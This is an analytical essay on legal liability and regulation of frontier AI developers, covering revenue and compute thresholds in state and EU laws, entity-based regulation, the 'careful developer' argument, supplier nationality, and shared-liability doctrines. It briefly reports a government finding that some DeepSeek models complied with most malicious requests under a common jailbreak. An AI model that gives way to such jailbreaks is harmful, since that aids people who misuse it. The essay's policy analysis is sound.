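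| Company's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving from a $3 million precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $375 million | $3.75 million | $0.75 million | $3 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Companies with less than $375 million in assets skip the precaution. If ten companies with $100 million each replace a single company with $1 billion, and each runs its own risky product, the yearly chance of at least one accident rises from 0.2% to 9.6%. If all ten took the precaution, the chance would be 2%, so most of the increase comes from the companies' smaller assets rather than their number.

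The poorer company may also stay in a business that nobody should be in. Suppose the product earns $4 million a year before the costs of precaution and accidents. A company that can pay for its accidents would spend $3 million on the precaution and expect to pay $2 million in damages, so it drops the product. The poorer company, with $100 million, skips the precaution, expects to pay $1 million in damages, and keeps $3 million. Shavell's own example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

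The problem shrinks a little if courts hold a company liable only when it was negligent. A company that takes the precaution then owes no damages, so the precaution is worthwhile once the company owns $300 million. Shavell proves in general that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under this rule.

Shavell also considers compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements as remedies. If an insurer can check whether a company takes the precaution, it charges $2 million with it and $10 million without, so the company takes the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the insured company takes no care, whereas an uninsured company would at least have its own assets at risk. Insurers could easily be unable to check precautions for AI or pathogens, because they have few past accidents to learn from. In *Minimum asset requirements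 and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that asset requirements may shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to do millions of dollars of damage but have an expected damage of only $100,000, which its owner might gladly pay.

Direct safety rules work regardless of a company's assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require. They are also the only one of these remedies that does much about the worst cases, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic that cost trillions.

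### Which developers the laws select

By contrast, American states have exempted small developers from most of their AI safety rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

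The revenue threshold resulted from bargaining. An early version of the bill set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the concessions to opponents, along with the removal of independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act at first defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois passed a law with the same revenue threshold in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first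 of the three states' laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits start in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can give models below the threshold the same designation, based partly on how many users they have.

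The table applies these tests to four hypothetical developers. Its last column uses a test proposed by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, which covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

| Developer | Full duties under the state laws | EU duties for systemic risk | $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research, 10²⁷ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
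| $20 million revenue, $2 billion research, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| $20 billion revenue, $500 million research, 3 × 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes | No |
| $20 million revenue, $50 million research, 10²⁴ operations, skilled at designing pathogens | No | Only if the Commission adds it | No |

The second developer is a realistic case. By the spring of 2025 Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion and had nothing to sell. The fourth developer is the most worrying, and lawsuits deter that kind of company least. Even a developer just over the revenue line might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which California defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

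California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse an answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's AI model. The companies' frameworks mostly leave open whether a rival's model counts. Under the California law, a large developer that rewrites its framework because its rivals are lax must publish its reasons within 30 days. Using an existing clause, such as OpenAI's on rival developers, might not count as rewriting the framework.

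### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target companies rather than models because models change too fast. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, which got better results by using more computing power to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used far less than 10²⁶ operations in training.

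Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count the computing that generated artificial training data, a failed run that the developer restarted, and all the computing a model does after release if it keeps learning. Each state could decide differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, even though the public depends on them to do so. There is also no agreed way yet to measure many of these abilities.

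Their other argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. A developer might own a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. They compare AI with banking, where one bad management decision can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships.

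The first argument for regulating the model is convenience. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that training compute is fairly easy to measure and, among models of the same type, closely tracks ability. Regulating by compute also spares small developers, who can't afford that much computing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and electricity use. But o1 weakens all these points.

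A better reason is that the hazard depends on what the product can do. Someone who wants a pathogen will go to whichever supplier has the weakest safeguards, and if the law exempts small companies, he will know where to look. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered the fourth developer in the table. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

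Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies and admit that they don't have a very good answer. The California Legislature made a similar concession in the law, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about companies that split themselves up to stay under the threshold, because courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and so few companies could credibly claim to be at the frontier that attempts to do this would stand out.

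Company tests and compute tests suit different harms. Theft, sabotage and accidents during development depend on how a company is run, and the biggest developers have the most to steal. A compute test does little about a company that guards its secrets badly. Misuse by customers depends on the least careful supplier of a given ability, however small, so a company test does little to stop people determined to misuse it. A law can use both tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such mixtures are worth considering.

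### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Several AI companies have justified their existence by their founders' intentions. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They launched OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution setting out how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company called its strategy a calculated bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less.

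An arms dealer who says "if we do not supply it, someone else will" claims only that his sale makes no difference. A careful developer who uses a version of this argument claims to make things better, which is true only if it stays careful and either replaces a less careful developer or makes the others more careful.

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a newcomer is half as likely to cause one.

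| What happens | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 3.9% |
| It replaces one of the four | 3.5% |
| It joins them, and the others don't change | 4.4% |
| It joins them, and the others become an eighth less dangerous | 3.9% |
| It joins them, and the others hurry and become a tenth more dangerous | 4.8% |

A new supplier that is twice as careful as the existing ones still increases the total hazard unless it pushes one of them out or reduces the others' risk by at least an eighth.

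There is little sign that careful newcomers have displaced existing developers. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and all three companies are now at the frontier. Anyone who thinks the existing developers are careless can use the same argument to justify entering the field, so it sets no limit on the number of suppliers.

There is better evidence that safety-minded suppliers improve the others. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In 2025 the California Legislature described such frameworks as an industry best practice and made them compulsory for large developers. Anthropic endorsed that law, while OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill the year before. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, since the British government was also asking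 companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

New suppliers have also made existing ones move faster. OpenAI's founders set it up to protect the world from a careless Google, but after its ChatGPT became a success at the end of 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and announced a rival chatbot within about ten weeks.

The companies' record of staying careful is mixed at best. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, citing global competition. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*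 claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for federal AI legislation, so it has a reason to put this strongly, but the published policies support much of the claim.

Some evidence suggests that a supplier's intent matters. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off public sale in April 2026, and OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November. Both decisions probably cost the companies money. A company that means well may therefore behave better than one that doesn't, especially when its own tests give alarming results. But good intentions have been a poor guide to whether a company will keep a particular promise once its rivals are close, and close rivals are a premise of the argument.

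Bad intent is a more reliable guide to the hazard than a supplier's size or identity. Some exporters of nuclear technology wanted their customer to get the bomb, and inspections could not have made them good suppliers. It is safer to judge other suppliers by their conduct. California's frontier AI law helps a little with this by forbidding large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

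### When nationality is evidence

An antivirus program has to read every file on a computer, and its maker updates it constantly. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It cited the software's access to computers, the ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence agencies compel the company to help. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to anyone in the United States, adding that Kaspersky could install malicious software on customers' computers or withhold updates.

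Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy, complained that the ban rested on theoretical concerns, and offered to let outsiders check its products. The department concluded that no such arrangement would be enough. In 2018, a federal appeals court had upheld an earlier ban on government use, reasoning that Congress had acted to prevent harm, not to punish the company. Officials therefore didn't have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

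Kaspersky's nationality was evidence of risk because its product gave the company lasting access, a hostile government could secretly compel the company to act, and customers would have struggled to notice. The same Russian laws would have had almost no bearing on the risk of buying a product that gave its maker no such access, such as an office chair.

From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined telephone network equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, at a centre that Huawei paid for. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the British government, didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Hackers from any country could exploit the defects, and a rule based only on the supplier's nationality would not have revealed them.

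In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later it ordered operators to remove all of Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the government's security advisers no longer felt able to vouch for the replacements. Huawei's nationality had not changed, but Britain could no longer check its work. The ban left British operators with two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, and the government announced a plan to attract others.

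The worry depends on how people use a product, as the case of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority blocked it in January 2025, saying that the company's answers about personal data were inadequate. Australia banned it from government devices the next month as a security risk, though the minister responsible insisted that the policy didn't single out any country. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an American company can run the models on American servers without sending any data to China.

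Any hidden flaw in the model would remain. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that one DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that models from the same family complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. An American agency has its own reasons to publish a comparison like this between American and Chinese products. Weak safeguards would matter just as much in a model from California. Where officials can measure safeguards directly, the supplier's nationality adds little to what they know about misuse.

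Other countries can apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents showing that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance devices. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a single letter ordering it to cut off foreign users. The danger from a supplier's home government depends on who the customer is, so an American supplier may be a safe choice for a government agency in Washington but a poor one for a bank in Jakarta.

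### When several suppliers share the blame

A person who sues for damages normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. Several suppliers can each escape liability under that test because each, like Parfit's gunmen, can claim to have made no difference. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a case in which a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even though the other fire might have destroyed the property on its own.

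Many such court cases involved asbestos. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for over thirty years, using several manufacturers' products, and developed asbestosis and a cancer called mesothelioma. Although nobody could say which exposure had made him ill, a federal appeals court let his family recover damages from the manufacturers in 1973, because the harm builds up with exposure and a jury could find that each manufacturer had contributed.

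The English case of Fairchild, in 2002, was harder. Workers had developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos under several employers, and scientists couldn't tell whether the disease comes from one exposure or many. The House of Lords held that an employer who had wrongfully and materially increased the risk was liable. Four years later it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. Since then, a victim has been able to collect full damages from any one of the liable employers, and that employer must then try to recover shares from the others.

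The difference matters most when some of the suppliers are bankrupt, as many asbestos companies were. If the only solvent employer was responsible for a tenth of the risk, the victim recovers a tenth of the damages under the Lords' rule and all of them under Parliament's. Parliament's rule partly solves the judgment-proof problem for victims by making solvent suppliers pay the bankrupt ones' shares.

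From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would have to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills.

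Over many lawsuits, each company then pays for roughly the harm it caused, provided all the products are equally dangerous. The rule works badly when they aren't. Suppose four companies of equal size together cause $100 million of harm, and one of them halves the danger of its product. This prevents $12.5 million of harm and reduces the total to $87.5 million. The company still pays a quarter of the total, so it saves only about $3.1 million. With *n* equal companies, each saves only 1/*n* of the harm it prevents.

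Shared liability works better if courts exempt careful suppliers. Suppose an attacker got the same help from four AI models, any one of which would have been enough, and did $100 million of harm. If each developer can escape liability by pointing to the other three, none pays and none has a reason to improve. If the court instead divides the $100 million among the developers that skipped a $20 million safeguard, each saves at least $25 million by buying it. All four then have a reason to buy the safeguard, which costs them $80 million in total and prevents the harm.

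American courts have mostly refused to apply Sindell to other products. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to divide liability among handgun makers by market share, because guns aren't identical and the makers' sales practices had fed the illegal market to different extents. AI models differ at least as much in their abilities and safeguards. A victim may not need to rely on market shares if the company that ran the model kept records of who used it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records if the attacker ran it at home, and a victim who identified the model anyway might find that the developer has few assets or is outside the court's reach.
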